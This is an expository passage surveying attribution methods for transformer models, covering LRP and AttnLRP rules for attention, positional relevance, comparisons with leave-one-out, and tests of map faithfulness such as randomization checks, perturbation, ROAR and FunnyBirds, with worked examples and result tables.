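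Summing the relevance maps of an answer's tokens can hide how the answer came about. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and the map for the first assigns 3 to a word in the passage and 1 to a word in the question. The second token completes a name, so its map assigns 0.5 to each of those words and 4 to the first answer token. The summed map then has 3.5 for the passage word, 1.5 for the question word and 4 for the first answer token, so someone who looks only at the prompt misses nearly half of the relevance.

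A single logit also mixes two kinds of evidence. Some words make a verb likely at this point in the sentence, and others make one form of the verb likelier than another. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, separate them by explaining the difference between two logits. Here is an invented example for the word after "the keys to the cabinet":

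| | Relevance for "are" | Relevance for "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "keys" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "to the" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "cabinet" | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Total (the logit) | 12 | 9 | 3 |

"Cabinet" is the brightest word in the map for "are", but in the map of the difference between the two logits, it counts slightly against "are", and "keys" accounts for the choice. The difference is also more meaningful than either logit alone, because adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the difference nor the model's probabilities. But the map of the difference depends on the alternative, so asking why the model wrote "are" instead of "were" would give a different map.

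### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. An attention head then computes a weighted sum of value vectors with fixed weights, so the basic LRP rule applies to it.

If an attention head attends to two tokens with weights 0.25 and 0.75, and both tokens have the value 4 in one dimension, the head's output in that dimension is $0.25 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 4 = 4$. If this output has a relevance of 4, the first token's value receives 1 and the second's receives 3. The attention weights receive no relevance, and neither do the queries and keys that produced them.

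These rules are easy to program. One can mark the right quantities as constants in the forward pass, run the ordinary backward pass and multiply the gradient by the input. Arras and colleagues prove that the result equals the relevance that explicit LRP rules would give, and the same method works for state-space models. They also note that early implementations, including that of Ali and colleagues, left out the small networks between the attention steps. The first implementation they know of for a complete transformer dates from 2023.

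Holding attention fixed leaves out a token's influence on where the model attends. In the prompt "Paris is in France. Rome is in Italy. Rome is in", the last "Rome" matters largely because it makes the model attend to "Italy". If that were its only influence, it would receive no relevance, although replacing it with "Paris" would change the answer.

### How AttnLRP treats attention

Achtibat and colleagues propagate relevance into the attention weights as well, which requires a rule for products and a rule for the softmax.

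When a layer multiplies two numbers, AttnLRP gives each of them half of the product's relevance, since neither has a better claim than the other. For the output $O = AV$ of an attention head, where $A$ holds the attention weights and $V$ the values, the rule is

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Here $j$ is the token that attends, $i$ is the token it attends to, and $p$ is a position within the value vector. The formulas leave out the usual small stabilizer.

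In the example above, the two products are 1 and 3, so they receive 1 and 3 of the relevance. Each then splits its share equally between its factors:

| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The total is still 4. Without the halving it would be 8, which is the doubling problem from the previous section.

The relevance of the attention weights has to pass back through the softmax to the raw scores $x_i$ from which the model computed them. AttnLRP uses

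$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

where $s_i$ is the attention weight that belongs to score $x_i$. This is Input×Gradient applied to the softmax alone.

Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 arise, for instance, from raw scores of 0 and 1.10. The relevances of the weights are 0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 2, so the brackets are $0.5 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0$ and $1.5 - 0.75 \times 2 = 0$. The scores therefore receive no relevance, as they should, because both tokens have the value 4 and shifting attention between them would leave the output at 4.

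If the values are 1 and 5 instead, the output is still $0.25 + 3.75 = 4$, but the attention weights receive 0.125 and 1.875. The brackets become −0.375 and 0.375, and the scores receive 0 and about 0.41. The second token's score now receives positive relevance because more attention to that token would raise the output. The product rule then divides the 0.41 equally between the query and the key.

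In both cases most of the relevance that entered the softmax has disappeared. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss. Even when all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ tokens outputs $1/N$ for each, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs, much like a bias in an ordinary layer. Forcing the total to stay the same can also give relevance to a score of zero, and the next step backwards then divides by that zero. In the Everest example, two variants that enforced conservation at the softmax produced relevances as large as $10^{15}$, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

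Like Ali and colleagues' method, AttnLRP passes relevance unchanged through the division in layer normalization. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero, which gives a theoretical reason for what had been a practical fix.

Newer language models contain more multiplications. In LLaMA 2, the feed-forward network after each attention step multiplies two vectors, one of which acts as a gate on the other. Mixtral adds a router that uses a softmax to weight the outputs of several expert networks. AttnLRP applies its product and softmax rules to these parts as well.

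### Tests of AttnLRP

In their perturbation tests on text, Achtibat and colleagues replaced token vectors with zeros one by one, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse. They recorded the logit after each step and measured the area between the two curves, which is near zero when the relevance scores are random. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and 4,000 samples per dataset to test film review classification and next-word prediction on Wikipedia articles.

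A separate test used SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages. Achtibat and colleagues kept the questions the model answered correctly and checked whether the token with the highest relevance was inside the answer in the passage.

| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews (area) | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia (area) | Mixtral, top token in answer | Flan-T5-XL, top token in answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
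| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Attention with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fixed attention weights (Ali and colleagues) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP is best or joint best in every column. Rollout does worse than a random map on LLaMA 2, which is consistent with its tendency to concentrate relevance on the first token in left-to-right models. Attention with gradients, the simpler method of Chefer and colleagues, comes within about 10 percent of AttnLRP on Wikipedia and ties with it on Flan-T5. However, its maps contain more background noise than AttnLRP's. On Mixtral, the area its map shares with the answer is 40 percent of their combined area, compared with 72 percent for AttnLRP. AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time and records the effect,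 scores higher than both on that measure, at 83 percent.

The question-answering test assumes that the model relied only on the answer's location in the passage. Achtibat and colleagues concede that this isn't quite true and use the test to look for a trend. In one example, Mixtral had to name the country in which Normandy lies. AttnLRP highlighted "France" most strongly, and the version with fixed attention weights highlighted "Normandy". The model presumably needed both words, although AttnLRP's map looks better.

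The gap on Mixtral, 0.96 against 0.50, comes only partly from attention. Replacing the older rules one kind of layer at a time raised the score to 0.70 with the new attention rules, then to 0.78 with the new rule for gates and 0.96 with the new rule for the router. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates or routers, so Achtibat and colleagues extended the older method to them by treating the gates as constants too. More than half of AttnLRP's lead on Mixtral is therefore a lead over that extension. On Flan-T5, which has neither gates nor a router, the lead is about 0.03.

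For vision transformers, the bigger improvement came from a rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as a unit's output, which made the maps less noisy. On ViT-Base, the rule raised the area for the method with fixed attention weights from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP reached 6.19 with the same rule. The researchers tuned the strength of the extra weight with perturbation tests. They saw no such noise in language models and suspect that this is partly because text is discrete.

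#### Cost

Tracing relevance takes about as long as one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is, while removing one token at a time needs a run for every token. But the backward pass has to keep activations in memory. Achtibat and colleagues could not compute AttnLRP maps for a 70-billion-parameter model with a 4,096-token input on four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, even when recomputing activations to save memory, although the removal method fitted on the same hardware.

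#### Relevance of single neurons

LRP also assigns a relevance to every intermediate unit, and Achtibat and colleagues used this to find neurons to change. The model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responds most strongly to sentences about cold weather. For a prompt about children who love sugar, the most relevant neuron was one in layer 18 associated with sweets. When the researchers switched off the first neuron and strongly amplified the second, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

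This is an intervention, so it is better evidence than a plausible heatmap. But it doesn't show how much the model depended on the "cold" neuron, because strongly amplifying a neuron about sweets might change the answer whether or not the "cold" neuron is active.

### Relevance for a word's position

A sentence's meaning depends on word order, which a transformer needs to receive separately. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the input. Many recent ones, including LLaMA, use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the token's position.

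Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that all earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the part of the input that encodes position. Suppose a model adds a position vector to each word's vector, and one entry is 0.6 in the word's vector and 0.2 in the position vector. If their sum has a relevance of 0.4, the basic LRP rule gives 0.3 to the word and 0.1 to the position. A map that records only the words' shares omits the 0.1, so its total no longer matches the output. This omission matters most in tasks that depend on position, such as checking whether a certain word comes first.

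The repair treats each input as a pair of a token and its position, and collects relevance for both. With added position vectors, it divides the relevance as in the example. With rotary encoding, the position has a separate entry in every layer, which receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key. To get one score per token, the method adds up the positive relevance of the token and of its position entries. It otherwise follows AttnLRP.

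Bakish and colleagues tested the method on fine-tuned text classifiers, on LLaMA 3 without further training, and on the vision transformer DeiT. They report clear gains over AttnLRP on both text and images. They also report that positional relevance alone sometimes beat established methods, and that in images it covered more of the object and was less fragmented.

For models with rotary encoding, "lost" may be too strong. The rotation is linear in the query, so AttnLRP can pass all of a rotated query's relevance on to the query itself. The relevance then ends up with the words, and the disagreement is about whether the words or their positions should receive it. The final step of the new method discards negative relevance, so the map no longer adds up to the output. It also merges the relevance of each word with that of its position. A highlighted word may therefore have mattered for its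 meaning or only for its position, and two separate maps would distinguish these cases.

### Which method suits which language model?

Arras and colleagues compared three methods on the same models: LRP with attention weights held fixed, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit. Because a transformer builds up its final state by addition, ALTI-Logit can divide the logit among the outputs of all the layers. It then divides each attention layer's share among the tokens that the layer attended to. It holds the attention weights fixed and doesn't trace the outputs of the small networks between attention layers any further back.

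The test used about 29,000 natural sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Arras and colleagues computed relevance for the difference between the two verbs' logits and treated the verb's subject, identified by a grammar parser, as the correct evidence. They counted a hit if one of the two most relevant tokens belonged to the subject, and used only sentences in which the model had chosen correctly.

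| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, fixed attention weights | AttnLRP | Plain gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | not tested | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | not tested | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.277 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.241 |
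| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.241 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the model family. AttnLRP ranks first by a wide margin on Llama but third on both sizes of GPT-2, where ALTI-Logit ranks first. The plain gradient ties for first on BERT-base but is barely better than chance on Llama. The results are mostly similar for both sizes within a family, so these differences are unlikely to be noise. Arras and colleagues could not explain them, since the models have largely similar components. Llama's gates are one possible explanation, because AttnLRP's rule for gates helped so much on LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, but this test didn't isolate their effect.

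Small details of such a test can matter as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark of the same kind marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to another one. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on that benchmark's measure, the average reciprocal rank of the first correct token. With the right subjects marked, it scored 0.81. Arras and colleagues also tried a measure that expected positive relevance on the subject and zero or negative relevance everywhere else. Every method scored at about chance level or worse, so the sign of a token's relevance evidently doesn't identify the subject.

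The newer *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the choices in these rules explicit. It starts with the vector that the output layer uses to score the target token and carries it backwards through the layers. At each attention head, three weights that sum to one set how much goes through the queries, the keys and the values. The mathematics does not determine these weights, so the user can choose them. Putting all the weight on the values corresponds to holding attention fixed, and AttnLRP's equal splits correspond to a half for the values and a quarter each for the queries and keys.

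Jantsch and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing either the top-ranked tokens or all the others and measuring the probability of the correct next token. Their score is the probability that remains when only the top tokens are kept, minus the probability that remains when they are zeroed, summarized over different numbers of tokens. On questions about a passage, the new method scored 74.8, Integrated Gradients 61.6 and rollout 28.9. The last token's average attention weights scored almost as high as the new method, at 72.4, probably because the model copies these answers from the passage and attends to them as it does so. On film reviews, where there is nothing to copy, average attention scored 11.5 and the new method 30.2. The comparison included no version of LRP, so it doesn't show whether adjustable weights are better than AttnLRP's fixed ones.

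### Disagreement with removing one word at a time

Many people expect that deleting a word with a high attribution score will change the output a lot. Leave-one-out measures this directly by removing each token in turn and recording the change in the logit. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* examines how well LRP predicts these changes, and traces the errors to AttnLRP's product and softmax rules.

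#### The product rule

Multiplying 2, 3 and 4 gives 24 in whatever order one does it. AttnLRP's result depends on the order, because the rule halves the relevance at each multiplication:

| Computation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, either order | 24 | 24 | 24 |

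Attention contains a chain of this kind, since queries multiply keys and the result multiplies values. Linear attention has no softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can do either one first. The researchers built two linear-attention networks that classify handwritten digits with about 85 percent accuracy. The networks had the same weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, so they compute the same function, yet their AttnLRP maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. The maps' correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07.

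Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for the two networks, as its definition guarantees, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. A method can therefore give the same map for equivalent networks and still predict poorly what happens when an input is removed. In a standard transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications and fixes their order. The experiment shows that part of the rule is arbitrary, but it doesn't measure how much harm this does in an ordinary language model.

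#### The softmax rule

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* gives two reasons to distrust the softmax rule. If the raw scores are all near zero, the softmax gives every token about the same attention, and LRP may spread relevance over tokens whose removal would change almost nothing. If the scores are large but similar, attention is just as even, but removing a token could have a large effect. The rule relies on the slope at the current scores, which is a poor guide to the effect of a change as large as removing a token.

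To test this, the researchers compared AttnLRP with the older method, which holds attention fixed and so passes no relevance through the softmax. They used BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify single sentences from film reviews (SST) and whole reviews (IMDB). The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out and the score from a perturbation test that removes tokens cumulatively, from the top and from the bottom of the ranking. Higher is better for both, but perturbation scores are comparable only within a dataset.

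| Method | Sentences, correlation | Sentences, perturbation | Reviews, correlation | Reviews, perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| LRP, fixed attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubles the correlation on single sentences but makes almost no difference on whole reviews, perhaps because long texts contain many words that support the same prediction.

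The researchers then skipped the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. On sentences, skipping it in the last six layers gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it in all 12, while skipping it in the first six gave only 0.29. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The results on whole reviews don't support this well. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from skipping it in the first seven, eight or nine layers.

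The bottom row of the table shows that leave-one-out, the standard of comparison, ranks words for cumulative removal slightly worse than AttnLRP on sentences and much worse on reviews. If a review contains "dull", "tedious" and "boring", removing any one of them changes little, so leave-one-out gives all three low scores even though the prediction depends on them together. A low correlation between AttnLRP and leave-one-out can therefore reflect redundancy in the text as well as an error in the map. It still makes an AttnLRP map unreliable for predicting the effect of deleting one particular word. Deleting the word and running the model again gives the actual effect in a single forward pass.

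The paper doesn't offer a finished fix, but it suggests applying one propagation rule to a whole attention block instead of one rule per operation, much as engineers merge certain layers of convolutional networks before applying LRP. The product of 2, 3 and 4 shows why this could help. AttnLRP's rule also covers products of three factors, and applying it in a single step gives each factor 8, regardless of the order of multiplication. Leave-one-out also scores the three inputs equally.

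### From a generated word back to the image

Some language models also accept pictures. In a common design, a vision transformer turns the picture into image tokens, and the language model processes them in the same sequence as the words. If the model then writes "a dog catching a frisbee", a user may want to know which part of the picture led to "frisbee".

The procedure is the same as for text. One starts from the logit of "frisbee" at the position just before that word, traces relevance back to the start of the language model, sums it for each image token and arranges the sums in the patch grid. If the word has several tokens, one can add their maps. Starting from the difference between two logits, such as "frisbee" minus "ball", removes evidence that only suggests some object in that place.

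The relevance assigned to the words is as informative as the heatmap. Suppose the logit for "frisbee" is 10, with 7 units of relevance assigned to "a dog catching a" and 3 to the image tokens. The model may have predicted "frisbee" largely from the phrase. A heatmap of the image alone wouldn't show this, because rescaling makes 3 units look as bright as 10 would. But "dog" and "catching" may have come from the image at earlier steps, so a low share for the image doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. Tracing the relevance for those words as well would help show whether it did.

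An image token also contains information from other patches, because the vision transformer has already mixed them. To reach the pixels, relevance has to continue back through the vision transformer. This is a difficulty for AttnLRP, which worked well with the basic rule in language models but needed a separately tuned rule in vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues tested image classifiers and language models separately, so their results don't show how reliable a map is when relevance passes from one to the other. A direct check is to cover the frisbee, keep "a dog catching a" as the beginning of the caption, and measure how far the logit of "frisbee" falls.

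## How can one tell whether a map is true to the model?

Suppose a classifier distinguishes boats from cars by the presence of water, because almost every boat in its training photographs was on water. An accurate map for "boat" then marks the water, not the boat. Most people would prefer a map that outlines the hull, even though it misdescribes the classifier. The water map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model used, while the hull map is only plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects.

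The pointing game, overlap with outlined objects, and human ratings would all favour the hull map, so they can't show which map is faithful.

Looking at a map does not show whether it is true to the model either. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly similar to some attribution maps. They warn of confirmation bias, because a viewer who sees the outline of a bird readily takes it as the reason the network answered "bird".

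### Randomizing the weights and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that need no human judgement of what a map should show. One compares a trained network's map with the map for the same network after its weights are replaced with random numbers. A method that depends on what the network learned should give a very different map. They randomized the layers one after another, from the output down to the input, and computed a new map after each step until every layer was random. On Inception v3, an image classifier, this took 17 steps. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest trained, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

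The other test shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on such data until they had memorized more than 95 percent of the labels. On new images, these networks are no more accurate than chance. If a method produces the same maps for them as for networks trained on the true labels, it can't be explaining what the latter learned about digits.

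Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. When the network had been trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

When the signs were ignored, the Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient maps still resembled the originals after several blocks of weights were randomized, and the bird in the test image remained recognizable. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so in a picture of a handwritten digit only the ink can have a nonzero score. Random weights scramble which strokes count for or against the class, but the digit keeps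 its shape. Someone who sees only the absolute values could therefore mistake a random network for a trained one.

Grad-CAM's passing result also depends on how one measures similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns in two pictures. On this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may make even different ones score as similar.

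### Objections to the randomization tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would pass both tests, because its map would change whenever the weights changed, but the map would explain nothing about the network.

Failing the test may also be only weak evidence against a map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is about the version that randomizes layers starting at the output, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) recounts the objection that similarity can stay deceptively high because structure from the input and the sizes of activations survive this procedure. Suppose only the last layer is random. The layers below still respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the plain sky, so the random class score depends mostly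 on the bird. A faithful map of this partly random network should still mark the bird, but this would count against it in the test.

In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps of SplitLRP, a relative of LRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of VGG16 were randomized. Only SSIM showed a change, at 0.45 to 0.56. The reverse happened with Grad-CAM, whose maps looked unchanged when measured by SSIM. A single similarity score is therefore a poor basis for judging whether a map is true to the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on HiT, a vision transformer built to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps changed a great deal once all the blocks were randomized, although here too the measures differed, with Pearson correlation showing more similarity than rank correlation.

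*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check also depends on the pictures. If every picture has one object on a plain background, that object is the only interesting place for a map to mark, whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper instead uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit, another learns to name the shape, and a third stays random. A good method should mark the digit for the first network and the shape for the second in the same picture.

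This version is useful because a person looking at the picture can't guess the right map without knowing the network's task. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so Guided Backpropagation's maps depend at least partly on what a network has learned. But the test only requires a map to pick out the correct one of two objects, so a map could pass while getting everything within the object wrong.

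### What happens when parts are removed

Perturbation tests check the map more directly, by removing what it marks and measuring how the model's output changes. Their main weakness is that a photograph with parts removed is unlike the training data, so the model may fail either because it has lost information or because the image is unfamiliar.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, these reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, so about 63 of the 76 points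 lost had more to do with the unfamiliar input than with missing information.

The fill value adds to the problem. A black square is conspicuous on a snowfield and nearly invisible in a night scene, so filling with black removes something different from each picture. Grey, blur and random noise also have their own effects. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. Two studies that use different fill values can therefore rank the same methods differently, even if both are carried out correctly.

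The order of removal matters too. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tested maps for a vision transformer by setting its 196 patches to zero one at a time, and measured the area under the resulting curve. The ImageNet results were as follows.

| Method | Least important first (higher is better) | Most important first (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 |
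| LRP | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| AGCAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 |

BiCAM, the paper's own method, scores best on the difference between the two removal orders, but AGCAM is slightly better when the most important patches are removed first. That order mainly tests whether the map identifies the crucial evidence, while removing the least important patches first mainly tests whether it identifies what the model can do without. A user who wants to know why the model gave its answer may care more about the top of the ranking, and BiCAM is not the best choice for that purpose. Rollout comes last in both orders.

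Even with the same order, the scoring formula can change which method ranks higher. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) used both insertion and deletion to test models that answer questions about pictures. An insertion test adds parts back to an emptied input, highest-ranked first. On correctly answered questions from the MMStar collection, AttnLRP scored higher than rollout on the usual insertion score (0.560 to 0.541) but lower on a variant called MAS (0.389 to 0.403). VTRACE, the paper's own method, scored highest on both.

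In the same test, AttnLRP's insertion score was 0.572 on questions that the models got wrong, much the same as on those they got right. This is reassuring, because a faithful map has to explain mistakes too, and mistakes are often what people most want explained. A faithful map of a mistake could easily score poorly if it were compared with the evidence that a person would use.

Some recent methods learn to produce good rankings directly, which makes a high score harder to interpret. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to rank the regions of an image by their importance to a vision transformer. To show that its lead on removal tests is not an artefact of this training, the paper adds other measures, including overlap with outlined objects and a removal test called ROAD. These additions are sensible, but overlap with objects measures plausibility, and ROAD has its own bias. Faithfulness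 correlation, a common measure, barely distinguished the 13 methods in the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues address the problem of strange inputs with remove and retrain, or ROAR. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that it had already seen images with pixels replaced when it was tested. If the map found the important pixels, the new network should do badly. They trained five networks for each condition, on three collections of photographs.

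Removing the pixels chosen by standard methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) lowered the new networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

But this test measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one that the map explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. A small drop, however, doesn't show that the map is wrong. Removing the water from every training photograph of the boat classifier can lead a new network to recognize hulls instead. Its accuracy then barely drops, and the faithful map gets a bad score.

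Something similar seems to happen in an experiment Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR. They made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were related to the label, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 unrelated ones on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the top-ranked features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone. They conclude that only ROAR showed that the ranking was bad.

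This can also be read another way, because all 16 features in their formula contain the same random noise. A linear model can use the 12 unrelated features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The original model therefore almost certainly relied on features that alone contain no information about the label, and removing them did break it. A new model can manage without them because it can cancel the noise by weighing the 4 useful features against one another. So ROAR correctly found where the information about the label was, but the older test arguably better reflected what the original model did.

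#### The advantage of blurry maps

ROAR also favours maps with a certain shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of choosing pixels without using the model, on photographs of 200 bird species. The figures show the accuracy of the retrained networks. Under ROAR, a map scores better when that accuracy is lower.

| Pixels removed | 10% | 50% | 90% |
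|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 75.6% | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 28.2% | 5.3% |

A random rectangle scores very well as an explanation under ROAR because deleting it can remove the whole head from the image. When scattered pixels are deleted instead, their neighbours still show roughly what was there.

Blurring a map makes the removed pixels clump together in the same way. Blurring can't add information about the model, because it uses only the map. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred maps from various methods, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82 to 95 percent of the variation in scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought that method to the level of Grad-CAM.

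This probably explains part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The same effect makes the poor results of plain gradients weaker evidence against them, since their speckled maps would do badly on ROAR even if every speckle were correct.

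The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a boat exactly, the hole is boat-shaped, and the new network can identify the class from it. ROAD (remove and debias) is a modified test designed to reduce such effects, but the same blurring still improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Birds with removable parts

One can avoid many of these problems by using synthetic images in which parts of an object can be removed cleanly. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, rendered 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Because the images come from a graphics program, the researchers can render the same bird without its beak and leave no hole. They also included birds with missing parts in the training data, labelled with every species that fits the remaining parts, so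 that beakless birds fall within the training distribution.

To test a map, they remove each part in turn and record how far the class score drops. They then add up the map's values within each part and compare the two rankings. If $\rho$ is the rank correlation, the result for one image is

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Suppose the true order of importance is beak, tail, wings, feet, eyes, and the map swaps the beak and the tail. The rank correlation is 0.9 and the map scores 0.95. A random map scores 0.5 on average.

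Further tests check, for example, whether the map leaves unimportant parts unmarked and whether the maps for two species each mark the parts that belong to that species. The researchers also remove background objects and count how many can be removed with less than a 5 percent drop in the class score. This helps with the boat problem, because if a model depends on the background, marking the background is not a fault in the map.

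Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model and method. The LRP method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, applied to the vision transformer, had the second-highest overall score. BagNet came first. It scores small image patches separately and adds up the results, so an attribution map describes it naturally. The maps mostly highlighted the right areas, but every method was weak at ranking them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that an attribution map may be too crude a summary of a deep network.

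The "known answer" in these tests also has limits. The tests use only 50 species out of 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird. If the beak and the tail are each enough on their own, removing either one may change the model's output little, as with redundant words in leave-one-out tests on text. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their single-part test treats the model as if it handled each part separately. They also recommend testing on natural photographs, because cartoon birds can't represent all the difficulties of real ones.

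### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Experiments can cover only some models, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if it treats each feature separately whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which applies the order-averaging rule from economics, usually with the training data as its baseline.

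A score that satisfies completeness need not show how the model responds to small changes in a feature. Suppose a model has one feature, whose value is 1, and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be $f(1) - f(0)$, but this difference does not determine how the model behaves close to 1.

| Behaviour near 1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
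| Falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When a feature with a score of 1 increases, the output may rise, fall or stay the same. A feature with a score of 0 may still affect the output.

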